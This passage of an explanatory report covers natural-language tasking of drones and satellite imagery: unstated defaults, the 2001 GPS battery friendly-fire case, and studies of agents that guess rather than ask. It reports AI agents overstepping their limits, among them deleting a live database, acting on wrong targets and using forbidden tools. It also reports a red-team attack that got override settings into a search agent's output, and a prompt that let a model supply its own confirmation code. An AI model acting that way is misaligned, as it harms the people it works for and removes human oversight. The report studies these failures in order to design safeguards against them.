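Similarly, an empty list means only that the object is not in this picture. Tian and colleagues included absent objects because the target of a request may be outside the drone's current view. The object is absent in 7% of their benchmark's queries, but during a search it would be absent from nearly all the pictures. Searching a circle with a radius of 1 km takes about 109 pictures. If the object is in one of them, UAV-URNet, with its error rate of 3.6% on absent objects, would produce about four false boxes in the other 108, compared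 with about 17 for Gemma 4 and 105 for Qwen3.6. UAV-URNet would also miss the real object about half the time. Open fields would probably cause fewer false boxes than the benchmark's scenes, where annotators chose absent objects that could plausibly have been there.

Flying higher brings more candidates into one picture. To fit both A and B, the 60-degree camera would have to be at about 814 m, where each pixel covers 49 cm. A compound 50 m across would still span about 100 pixels, enough to compare A and B, but a car would shrink to about 7 by 4 pixels.

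## Values the operator never stated: the 2001 GPS reset and plain-language image orders

An operator who says "watch the compound" gives no height for the drone, so somebody or something has to choose one. Most of these choices are harmless. But on 5 December 2001, an American bomber attacked American and Afghan soldiers near Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, because a GPS receiver had replaced the intended target's position with its own, a value nobody had chosen.

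### The battery change

The Americans were Special Forces teams helping Hamid Karzai, whom Afghan delegates named the country's interim leader that same day, to advance on Kandahar. Taliban fighters held ridges nearby, and an Air Force controller on the ground was working out their position for aircraft overhead. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a *Washington Post* article, gives this sequence:

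1. The controller used a GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position in minutes and seconds, for a strike by a Navy F/A-18.
2. A few minutes later, as a B-52 bomber approached, he calculated a position again in decimal degrees, the format the bomber's crew required.
3. He had recorded the result when the receiver's battery died.
4. He changed the battery, and the receiver came back on showing its own position.
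5. He did not know that it did this, and gave the B-52 the American position.

The satellite-guided bomb flew accurately to the coordinates it received and killed three American soldiers. Sources disagree about how many Afghans died. *Defense Department Report, December 5*, a US government summary of that day's briefing, gives five Afghan dead and 19 Americans wounded. ARSOF History's *Weapon of Choice*, the Army's special operations history, gives at least six Afghan dead and perhaps 40 wounded. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* puts the Afghan dead at about 25, which one of Karzai's bodyguards and his brother supported. A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the war, told the newspaper that he had no reason to challenge that figure and that "we do not have good numbers."

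### The evidence for the battery story

Loeb's source is one unnamed senior defence official. The Los Angeles Times attributes the same explanation to anonymous defence officials, who may include Loeb's source. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) only summarises the *Post*'s article, and a later Associated Press list of friendly-fire cases credits unnamed Pentagon officials. As with the circular database check at Belgrade, repeating the explanation doesn't make it more likely to be true.

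The Army's history, the closest thing to an official account, attributes the strike to a "technological quirk" in the receiver, but only on the basis of "initial indications." Central Command declined to discuss the strike with Loeb because its investigation was still under review. A few days later the Pentagon released some of its findings on ten accidents in the war. Jelinek (2002), who covered the release for the Associated Press, describes several of the accidents but not this one. Central Command does not seem to have published its report on the strike.

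The explanation is still probably right, because it accounts for where the bomb fell. A guidance fault or a mistyped digit could have sent the bomb almost anywhere in the area, but very few mistakes would have sent it to the people who had requested it. Loeb writes that the controller had "recorded" the correct position, but doesn't say whether he wrote it on paper or stored it in the receiver. If he had it on paper, he could have compared the note with the screen.

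### Why the wrong value looked right

The receiver did not malfunction. People mostly use a GPS receiver to find their own position, so showing that position after a restart is a sensible default. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes aircraft accidents that investigators attributed to "mode confusion", in which software works as its designers intended but not as the pilots expect. The controller expected the screen to show the target's position, but after the restart it showed the receiver's own position in the same format.

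Suppose the target is at latitude 40.2500 and the controller is 2 km north of it, at 40.2680 (invented figures). Both are valid four-decimal latitudes in the area where the aircrew expects a target. If the receiver had come back on with an empty screen, the controller would have had nothing to read out. Even zeros would have been safer, since latitude 0, longitude 0 is in the sea off West Africa.

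The change of format also made the error harder to see. If both strikes were aimed at the same spot, the controller had given the F/A-18 a latitude of 40° 15′ 00″ a few minutes earlier. To compare that with 40.2680, he had to multiply 0.2680 by 60, which gives 16 minutes instead of 15.

No account mentions a label or warning on the screen. The official who spoke to Loeb called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and saw a training problem, because users did not know what the receiver did after a battery change. Training would help, but it relies on a tired person remembering an exception when it matters. The receiver could instead have displayed "your position" above the coordinates after restarting, or left the target blank until the controller re-entered it.

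Software later in the chain could also have caught the error. A program that knows where a request comes from can calculate the distance to the requested place. A distance of 2 km is unremarkable, but a distance of zero is a good reason to stop and check.

Restarts can lose other information too. The National Research Council describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 and showed its pilot contradictory airspeeds, one too fast and one close to a stall. A unit on board had recorded that one of its sensors had failed, but a software flaw kept it from rechecking that sensor after the power went off and on again. Small drones need a new battery after perhaps half an hour of flight. A tasking program that reopens after each battery change with the map centred on the operator, and takes "here" from the centre of the map, would repeat the 2001 mistake several times a day.

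### What "a recent picture of the port" leaves open

A satellite image order has more fields than a GPS position, so software has more chances to supply a value the user didn't state. If a user types "Get me a recent picture of the port" and the software already knows which port, seven things are still unspecified.

| Left open | Two reasonable choices | Effect of the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The quays, or the whole harbour and its anchorage | Ships waiting offshore are missing |
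| Date range | The last two days, or the last three months | The ship in the picture left weeks ago |
| Time zone | The port's own, or UTC, the world's reference time | The picture is from the wrong day |
| Resolution | 10 m per pixel, or 0.5 m | A 12 m container is one pixel long instead of 24 |
| Cloud limit | 10%, or 50% | The picture is old, or mostly white |
| Sensor type | Colour camera, or radar | Radar works at night and through cloud, but doesn't show colour |
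| Source | A picture from the archive, or a new one | The user waits and pays for a picture that already existed |

An unstated time zone can change which day's picture the user gets. In early March, Sydney is 11 hours ahead of UTC, so a satellite that passes over at 10:30 in the morning on 4 March takes its picture at 23:30 UTC on 3 March. If a user asks for "4 March" and the software searches by UTC date, it misses that picture and finds the one from 23:30 UTC on 4 March, which shows the port on the morning of 5 March. The picture is still labelled 4 March, so the user has no reason to suspect an error.

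A cloud limit doesn't guarantee a clear view of the port, because the percentage may describe the whole scene. A scene 100 km on each side covers 10,000 square kilometres, and a 5 km square around the port covers 25. Cloud over 0.25% of the scene could hide the port entirely, and the scene would still easily pass a 10% limit. The software could also reject a scene as too cloudy when the port is clear.

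The cloud limit also affects how recent the picture is. Suppose a satellite passes every five days and 30% of its pictures are clear enough. The chance that none of the last three was clear enough is 0.7³, or about 34%, and in those cases the newest picture within the limit is at least 15 days old. A user who would have accepted some cloud gets that picture instead of a newer one because of a limit they never set.

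An order may be wrong even if each choice in it is reasonable. If each of the seven values suits the user 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven suit the user in only about 70% of orders (0.95⁷).

### Searching an archive in plain language

A system can avoid choosing a value the operator never stated by leaving it out of the query. *TERRAQ* (Kefalidis, Plas and Koubarakis, 2025) describes a search engine for images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, which carry radar or optical cameras. One sample request is for all images "taken in January 2021" of an Italian region, with rivers near towns and forests and less than 10% cloud. The program matches the region to a database entry, converts "January 2021" to 2021-01, applies "less than 10%" to cloud cover, and combines these into a database query.

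The program builds its filters from the words of the request and has no step for inventing a missing date, so when the user names none, it presumably searches every date it has. The user gets too many pictures but can see their dates and choose. Leaving out the cloud limit is also safer than assuming everybody wants clear skies, because another sample request is for pictures with more than 10% cloud.

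Some hidden limits remain even when values are left out. The archive holds pictures from 2020 to 2022, so somebody who asks for "a recent picture of the port" can get nothing newer than 2022, however well the program interprets "recent".

Kefalidis and colleagues found no public test for questions about satellite archives, so they used a set of geographic questions instead. Their program answered 44.36% of them correctly, compared with 40.33% for their group's earlier program. An answer with even one extra item counted as wrong. The questions contain no dates, so the test measured how well the program handles places but not time.

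The SkyWatch agent comes closer to a commercial service. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system for the catalogue of SkyWatch, a Canadian company. One model chats with the user until the conversation turns to images or geographic analysis. A second model, given the catalogue's format rules and a prompt of more than 500 lines, then reads the conversation so far and writes a search.

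In the researchers' tests, the catalogue could parse every search the agent wrote. As with a drone plan that a parser accepts, a search can be valid and still be wrong, and Gao and colleagues don't report whether the searches matched what users had asked for. They also don't report what the agent does when a user gives no date, cloud limit or resolution. The agent can hold a conversation, so it could ask for these values, but the researchers didn't measure how often it does.

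The researchers chose small, fast models because writing a search in a fixed format doesn't need complex reasoning. Working out whether "recent" means two days or three months is harder, since it depends on why the person wants the picture.

The researchers tested the agent more thoroughly against hostile users. Another language model played the attacker for up to five turns and tried to make the agent write harmful searches. On a scale from 0 to 1, these attempts averaged 0.091, and most scored zero. But in rare cases, an attacker posing as an engineer got settings such as `override_all_filters=true` and `suppress_warnings=true` into the agent's output. A separate program that screened every message stopped all the attacks, but the researchers found it made conversation too rigid.

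The result matters even for ordinary customers, who won't attack the agent, because it shows that a search can contain settings unrelated to the picture the user wanted. A customer who reads only a chat reply would not see them. `suppress_warnings=true` is especially bad because it could hide the message that would have revealed another wrong value. If these settings are not on the catalogue's own list of fields, the catalogue could block them by rejecting any unlisted field.

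### Vague questions about a picture

*RemoteAgent* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers the step after the search, when the user already has a picture. It trains a vision-language model to work out which kind of analysis a vague question calls for. The model answers simple questions itself and sends detailed tasks, such as outlining every building, to specialised programs.

The researchers had a language model write everyday questions, such as "can you point out any planes here?", and paired them with standard tasks. The test had 100 questions for each of ten tasks. The trained model chose the right task 95.0% of the time, compared with 49% before training. The same model trained in the usual way, by imitating correct answers, was right 67% of the time.

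These questions leave less open than the port request does, because "here" always means the picture the user supplied, which fixes the area, date and sensor. The model can only output an answer or a call to another program. It cannot reply that a question is ambiguous, so its wrong guesses lead to answers that look as finished as the right ones. Yao and colleagues list the system's inability to correct itself among its limitations.

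One of their own examples has a bigger gap than the choice of task. They contrast a policymaker's request to "find areas with severe deforestation" with the technical instruction to mark the barren land in a picture. But barren land may never have had trees. Finding deforestation requires comparing the picture with an earlier one, and the policymaker named no earlier date. A program that marks barren land skips this comparison. If its map had a heading about deforestation, the policymaker could not tell from the map that the comparison was missing.

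The system responds in 1.18 seconds, against 79 to 200 seconds for an earlier agent that reasons in several steps. When a wrong guess wastes only a second and the user can see the result, guessing and letting the user correct it may be quicker than asking. This works for planes, which the user can see in the picture, but less well for deforestation, because the user can't tell from one picture whether trees once stood there.

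### From searching to ordering

All three systems work with existing images. Ordering new ones would be a small technical step. Gao and colleagues write that adapting their agent to another platform only requires replacing the format rules and call specifications, so a developer could give it the rules of a tasking service such as Planet's.

A wrong order for a new picture is harder for the customer to fix than a wrong archive search, which returns the wrong picture within seconds and can be rerun. The order reserves a satellite's time and may cost money, and with a 30-day window the customer may not discover the mistake for weeks. By then the ship may have gone, and no second order can photograph it. Defaults that are fine for an archive search therefore need review before anyone uses them for a new picture.

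### Why operators need defaults

Software has to fill in some values because nobody can state every one. The command to watch the compound supplied two of twelve fields, and an operator who had to dictate the other ten would be better off filling in a form. People also leave things out because they trust the listener to do the usual thing. A sailor who asks a colleague for a picture of the port expects a daytime picture of this port, and would be irritated by questions about UTC.

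The best answer to this problem is older than language models. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposes "delegation interfaces", which let a person hand a task to a machine much as a manager hands one to a subordinate. The model is a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and every player knows what to do because the team has agreed on it beforehand. The coach can also change one part of the play without explaining the rest. This requires the person and the machine to share a description of the task, from the overall goal to the individual steps. Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

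A team that often photographs ports might agree on a play called "harbour check":

| Field | Agreed value |
|---|---|
| Area | 5 km square around the main quay |
| Date range | Last 7 days |
| Time zone | The port's own |
| Resolution | 1 m per pixel or finer |
| Cloud limit | 20%, measured over the square |
| Sensor type | Colour camera, or radar if no colour picture qualifies |
| Source | Archive first, new picture only after approval |

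The operator can then say "Harbour check on Newport, but allow 50% cloud." The software fills in six values from the play, replaces the cloud limit with 50%, and marks the change. This order is as short as "Get me a recent picture of the port", but the operator has chosen every value, most of them in advance and without time pressure. The software still has to work out which Newport the operator means.

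A team can only prepare plays for tasks that recur, and a long list of plays becomes another menu to memorise. A cloud limit that works in July may reject every picture in January. New members may use a play's name for months without reading the values it sets. The controller was in roughly the same position with his receiver. Its restart behaviour was fixed and predictable, and somebody in the Air Force presumably knew about it, but that didn't help him.

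A language model could make up for some of this. It could match "a recent picture of the port" to a harbour check, load the agreed values, and list any that it changed. That way it would choose among plays that people have written instead of inventing seven values each time.

### What makes a default safe

Operators need to see each value and whether it came from them or from the software. Seeing the value can make it acceptable to clamp a drone's altitude, but it isn't enough by itself. At Cali, a line on the pilots' map showed where the top entry in the list would take them, and the controller in Afghanistan had the wrong coordinates in front of him. A small mark beside each value, giving its source as "you", "play" or "software", would be enough.

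The other differences show up when four defaults are side by side.

| Default | Marked as a default? | Does a bad value look wrong? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver restarts with its own position | Apparently not | No, it is a valid nearby position | Not once the bomb has fallen |
| Hidden 10% cloud limit in an archive search | No | No, the picture is clear but old | Yes, by searching again |
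| Planet's 30-day window | It appears in the reply | Yes, if the customer needs the picture this week | Probably, if the customer reads the reply in time |
| "Harbour check" | Yes | Often, because the team knows the usual values | Yes, before approval |

The cloud limit differs from the GPS reset only in how serious the consequences of a mistake are. That difference is a good reason to tolerate the limit in a search, but not to copy it into a program that orders new pictures or sends out aircraft, where the same value could be dangerous.

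A safe default should also stay the same until the operator changes it. The receiver's display changed because of a battery, which had nothing to do with the target. A language model can cause a similar problem by choosing a seven-day range for a request one time and a thirty-day range the next, much as the lost-dog search software chose different drones in different runs. Storing the values in a play, outside the model, prevents this.

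An operator who has to read seven values for every picture will soon stop reading them. Software can identify which ones to show by running the search again with another reasonable value. If a 10% cloud limit and a 50% limit both return this morning's picture, the limit made no difference and doesn't need to be shown. If the 50% limit returns this morning's picture and the 10% limit returns one from three weeks ago, the operator should see both dates.

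## Asking or guessing: agents given incomplete instructions

When a command could refer to either of two compounds or leaves out the end time, and no agreed play covers it, the software has to ask the operator or guess. Most of the evidence on whether software asks or guesses comes from computer agents, in which a language model runs commands and uses tools by itself.

### Coding agents with vague instructions

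Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each family, or 2,208 prompts in all. The versions vary in three ways:

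- how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels)
- how clearly it names the target (four levels)
- how far the consequences of a mistake would reach (two levels)

Only the wording of the instruction changes between levels, and the computer environment and the correct action stay the same. The wording ranges from naming one object in full to using a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.

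The agents worked in sealed-off test environments with per-action human confirmation switched off. After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state and recorded a boundary violation if the agent had acted on the wrong object or done more than the job required.

The abstract reports violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the share is 27.0% to 46.3%.

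| Program and model | Did only what the user intended | Violated a boundary | Violated a boundary, among runs that acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
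| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The lower figures show how often a vague instruction leads to trouble, while the higher ones show how unreliable these agents' actions are once they decide to act. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest number of both safe successes and violations because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked for clarification.

Naming the target made the largest difference. When the agent acted, it hit the wrong target in 9.6% of runs if the instruction named the target fully and in 75.1% if the instruction was vaguest. The agents became only slightly more cautious, acting in about 71% of runs with the clearest instructions and 60% with the vaguest. As a share of all runs, wrong targets therefore rose from about 7% to about 45%. An unclear action had a smaller effect, raising the wrong-target rate from 31.9% to 50.4%.

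### What carries over to drones

The wrong-target result applies best to drones. "Delete the old one" and "watch the compound" can each refer to several things, and the model picks a plausible one. A drone could do worse than a coding agent, which can list every branch in a repository and find that several are old. A drone's planner has only the objects on its map or in its imagery. If a second compound appears in neither, the planner finds only one and detects no ambiguity to ask about.

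The overall violation rates apply less well to drone tasking. Many violations came from commands that were too broad, and a planner that picks from a short menu of checked actions has fewer ways to do too much. Mistakes are also easier to undo. Ji and colleagues cite an agent that was supposed to work on a company's test system but deleted the company's live database and backups, whereas an operator who notices the wrong compound on the screen can send the drone to the right one.

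The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). If drone planners behave the same way, developers can't count on the model to be more careful near an airport or a school. Ordinary code with a list of those locations could require confirmation there, regardless of the model's output.

How often a model asks also depends on the program it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8% of runs inside Codex, its maker's own program, but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking. A drone planner that can choose only from a list of flight actions cannot include a question in its plan, so the list needs an action such as `ask_operator`.

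### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The models in UnderSpecBench are small or fairly old, but newer and larger ones also rarely ask questions. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work). Each combination tried 48 tasks with full instructions and with six incomplete versions, three times each, for 20,160 runs. "Ambiguous" means that the instruction allowed several readings, and "missing" means that it left the information out. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished.

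| Instruction | Asked | Finished the task | Finished and kept to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The last row is partly a product of the test, which held agents to rules they hadn't been told and gave them access to forbidden tools. Still, an agent could have asked whether it was allowed to open a file of passwords, and in 95% of runs it asked nothing. Similarly, if an operator doesn't mention that the team never flies over the school, a drone might take the short route over it, watch the right compound and report success. Asking more often about goals would not prevent this. The researchers estimate that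 if every question had received a full answer, success would have risen by 24 points when goals were missing but by only 3 when rules were missing.

Agents given incomplete instructions do better when they ask questions and get answers. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from existing benchmark tasks to make 285 incomplete ones, then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% without the tool and 78% with it, compared with 100% when the instructions were complete. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of trials, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on those tasks and did not improve.

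Pu and colleagues also found that vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. A phrase like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, but when the detail was deleted, they sometimes recognised that it was missing. The asking rates in the table above fit this pattern for goals and context, but not for rules. An operator who says only "watch" will probably get a question, while "watch the compound" is more likely to lead the software to pick a compound without asking.

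Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the web and write reports. They sorted the responses into those that asked for the missing details, those that stated an assumption and continued, and those that showed no sign of noticing. On the largest set of questions, with every kind of detail removed, two of the agents showed no sign of noticing in 87% and 93% of runs and asked in about 1% or fewer. The third, GPT-5.4, asked in 18% and showed no sign of noticing in 74%.

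One example question was about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the mention of the operation was removed, the answer shifted to patients who cough up blood, and the answer's score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Citations stayed as accurate as before across the study, so the agents wrote well-sourced answers to somewhat different questions.

In three of four comparisons, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice the gap in its instructions. This may be because agents notice only the worst gaps, so the result is weak evidence against stating assumptions. The timing of the statement matters more, because a reader finds the assumption in a finished report after the agent has done all the work, while a drone operator can see "I took 'the road' to mean the paved one" before takeoff and easily correct it.

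Tests on real drones are rarer and smaller. In *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026), an operator tells a drone to pick up the medicine from "the box" and take it to an injured person, with several boxes in view. If the drone's camera finds several possible targets, the drone asks aloud, for instance, "Should I take the red box?" In 20 trials with different arrangements of boxes, a planner that didn't ask succeeded only 35% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three boxes.

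### A calibrated rule for asking

Software that can ask for clarification needs a rule for when to ask. Somebody picked the 0.85 threshold in the earlier voice-command example with no way of knowing how many errors it would let through. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) showed how to set the threshold from past commands so that the error rate has a known limit. Their system, KnowNo, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction.

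A language model first lists up to four possible readings of a command, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each reading a score, and the scores add up to 1. To set the threshold, people collect *N* past commands and mark the correct reading of each. If *sᵢ* is the score that the model gave to the correct reading of command *i*, the program does the following:

1. It calculates *κᵢ* = 1 − *sᵢ* for every past command, which is large when the model gave the correct reading a low score.
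2. It sorts these values and takes the one in position *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉ from the smallest. Here *ε* is the error rate that the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value *q*.
3. For a new command, it keeps every reading with a score of at least 1 − *q*.
4. If it keeps one reading, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, the robot asks the person to choose.

The guarantee is

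P(the correct reading is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

Suppose a team has 19 past commands and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so *q* is the second-largest *κ*, which comes from the correct reading with the second-lowest score. If the three lowest scores were 0.12, 0.30 and 0.34, the threshold is 0.30.

The operator says "watch the compound north of the road", and the model scores compound A at 0.52, B at 0.36, C at 0.05 and "not listed" at 0.07. A and B pass the threshold, so the software asks the operator which one to watch. If the operator instead says "the compound between the two roads" and A scores 0.90, only A passes and the software sends the drone without asking.

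The guarantee follows from counting. If the new command comes from the same source as the old ones, its correct reading is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which happens at most 2 times in 20. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how good the model's scores are. KnowNo still met its target after a switch to GPT-3.5, which had an odd preference for options D and E, but it asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

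The 10% is an average over possible sets of past commands, so the error rate from any one small set may be higher. With 19 examples, there is about an 8% chance that the system will keep the correct reading less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which gave them 99% confidence that the target would hold. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half.

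The guarantee also covers all commands together, including those the software asked about. Suppose the software handles 100 commands, asks about 60 and gets 10 wrong. If all 10 are among the 40 it didn't ask about, an operator who assumes it is right whenever it doesn't ask will be wrong a quarter of the time. A team that wants to limit errors on commands the software doesn't ask about has to measure that rate separately.

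In the robot trials, the guarantee required a lot of questions. A robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. A better model would distinguish more clearly between the possible meanings of an instruction and ask less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a training method that reduced both the number of options models kept and how often they asked.

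### When new commands differ from old ones

The rule depends on new commands resembling those used to set the threshold. A threshold set with examples from farmland, where most commands fit one or two compounds, may fail in a city where a command could fit 20. The correct reading will often score lower in the city because the total is split among more candidates. The threshold can also become outdated if operators change how they speak or the developer updates the model.

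In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) studied simulated robots that follow directions such as "enter the second door" through a building, choosing the next move at each step. A 90% guarantee for each step would hold across all ten steps of a route only 35% of the time, if the steps were independent. Like KnowNo's version for tasks with several steps, their method scores each past route by its worst step and sets the threshold from those scores.

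When the past and new routes came from the same mix of buildings, the method met its route-level target almost exactly. When the researchers set the threshold in familiar buildings and tested it in new ones, only one of six combinations of model and dataset reached the target. The average share of steps covered still stayed above the target, so readers who saw only that average would have missed the failure. A drone team that moves to a new region should collect fresh examples before it relies on the old threshold.

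The rule also requires that the person answer correctly and that the model's input text list the objects in the scene. If the map doesn't show compound B, the model can't score B, and only the "not listed" option could prompt a question.

### What a question costs

Feliren and colleagues also simulated a helper who always knew the right move. Their robot asked this helper whenever it kept more possible moves than a set limit, and they varied the limit.

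| Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The early questions helped the most. Raising the asking rate from 0% to 6.4% added 0.9 points of success per point of asking, while raising it from 32.3% to 68.7% added 0.2. Real helpers are slower than the simulated one and make mistakes, so the last rows are probably too optimistic.

Telling an agent that the user is busy makes it ask fewer questions, but it also skips some that it needs. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 trials, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The answers improved its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so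 each question to the executive helped more on average.

A question is only worth asking if the answer would change what the software does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers wouldn't help it choose, but asking for the latest acceptable arrival time would. The method runs the task from the same point with and without a question and trains a small model to predict the difference in outcome. The agent asks only if the model predicts that a question will improve the outcome. With a four-billion-parameter model, this method had the best average score in all ten comparisons, though none involved robots.

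The same reasoning works for the compounds. Suppose a drone hovers in the middle of the invented map, at (1,000, 1,000), flies at 10 m/s, and the software considers A 70% likely and B 30%. If it guesses A and the operator meant B, the drone flies 447 m to A and then 943 m to B, instead of 806 m straight to B. That wastes 584 m, or 58 seconds, if the operator notices at once. The expected loss is 0.3 × 58, or about 17 seconds, barely longer than a question takes. If the operator needs ten minutes to notice, the expected loss is over three minutes, and asking is better. The software therefore has more reason to ask when the compounds look alike from the air, since the operator may be slow to notice the mistake, than when they are far apart.

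Time pressure is a weaker reason not to ask than it seems. Most ambiguities in a command are present before takeoff, when a question delays the drone by seconds. In the air, the drone can often start with whatever the possible interpretations have in common. For example, flying 200 m north from the middle of the map brings it closer to both A and B, and the operator can answer during the 20 seconds this takes. If no answer comes, the drone can hover between them or go to the likelier one and report that it guessed. The team should choose between these options in advance, because an operator too busy to answer the question will probably be too busy to make that choice.

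### Routine approval

A system can avoid deciding when to ask by asking for approval every time. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Ji and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations. Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue" and has added a mode that asks less often.

The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without looking, because careful users would also approve 93% of the proposed actions if the other 7% were bad. But somebody who has approved the last 13 prompts has little reason to read the next one carefully. The same applies to a drone operator whose software is usually right.

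A confirmation step also fails if the model can supply the confirmation itself. One of the requests in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone trials included an authorisation code and told the model to use it for any tool that required confirmation. The step protects the operator only if the answer comes from the operator's own screen or voice, through a channel the model can't write to.

Careful reading isn't enough either if the plan is in a form that people can't check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether sets of rules would keep a simulated player safe and let it finish its task in capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, the notation that the drone system with the moving deadline uses. On average, people judged 45% of the sets correctly. They tended to accept the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on invalid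 ones, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is a poor result for anyone who wants an operator to approve a formula. It is weaker evidence about a map with a marked point, because recognising a compound is a more everyday skill than reading temporal logic. Operators would probably still tend to accept what they are shown, though, because they would still be starting from somebody else's plan.

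### Yes or no, a map, or a fingertip

Suppose the operator says "watch the compound north of the road" and means compound B, but the software selects compound A. Whether the operator can catch the mistake depends on how the software asks for confirmation.

| What the operator sees or does | Likely result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Watch the compound north of the road?" Yes or no | Yes | The question fits B as well |
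| "Watch the compound 200 m north of the paved road?" Yes or no | No, if the operator thinks about the distance | A hurried operator says yes |
| A map with A highlighted and B marked as another match | The operator taps B | B may be missing from the map |
| The operator taps B while giving the command | The software never has to choose | The operator needs a free hand and a picture that shows B |

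A yes to the first question confirms as little as the "affirm" at Kunduz, because the operator would say yes whichever compound the software had chosen. The second question contains the software's interpretation. Unlike a map, it works over a radio or headset, but the operator has to work out which place the words describe.

When the map shows alternatives, the operator has to choose between places instead of approving a plan, and so can't answer "yes" out of habit. The software can offer alternatives only when it has kept more than one reading of the command, which is also when it should ask under the calibrated rule. If there is only one reading, it can show the point on the map and send the drone immediately, or wait a few seconds for an objection.

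De Cubber and Doroftei (2026), in *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, propose something similar at the Belgian Royal Military Academy. Their software would turn a command like "observe the area north of the building" into a structured task, show it to the operator, and summarise the planned actions before any drone leaves. It would handle only a fixed set of tasks and avoid assumptions that the operator hasn't stated. The design is sensible, but it is still a concept without a user trial. A summary also can't avoid every assumption, because somebody has to decide where "the area" ends.

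An operator can also point to a drone instead of describing it. Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose updating a 2014 tablet interface that works like a strategy video game. The operator selects drones on the map and then gives an order in plain language, which the software interprets together with the selection. Selecting drones by touch would avoid the most common error in the Swedish voice test, in which the software chose the wrong drone. In their proposal, the operator still describes objects in a drone's video in words, such as "follow the red sedan", although the operator could tap the car instead.

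Pointing at a map is also imprecise. If a phone shows the two-kilometre map on a screen 7 cm wide, a touch 1 cm across covers about 290 m of ground. That is precise enough to tell A from B, but not two houses 50 m apart, so the software should zoom in when several objects lie under the finger. Gloves, bright sunlight and a moving vehicle make touches less accurate. Pointing also can't express a duration or a condition. If the operator taps B and adds "Watch this one until the patrol arrives", the tap identifies the target and the words specify when to stop, so the software only has to ask which patrol.
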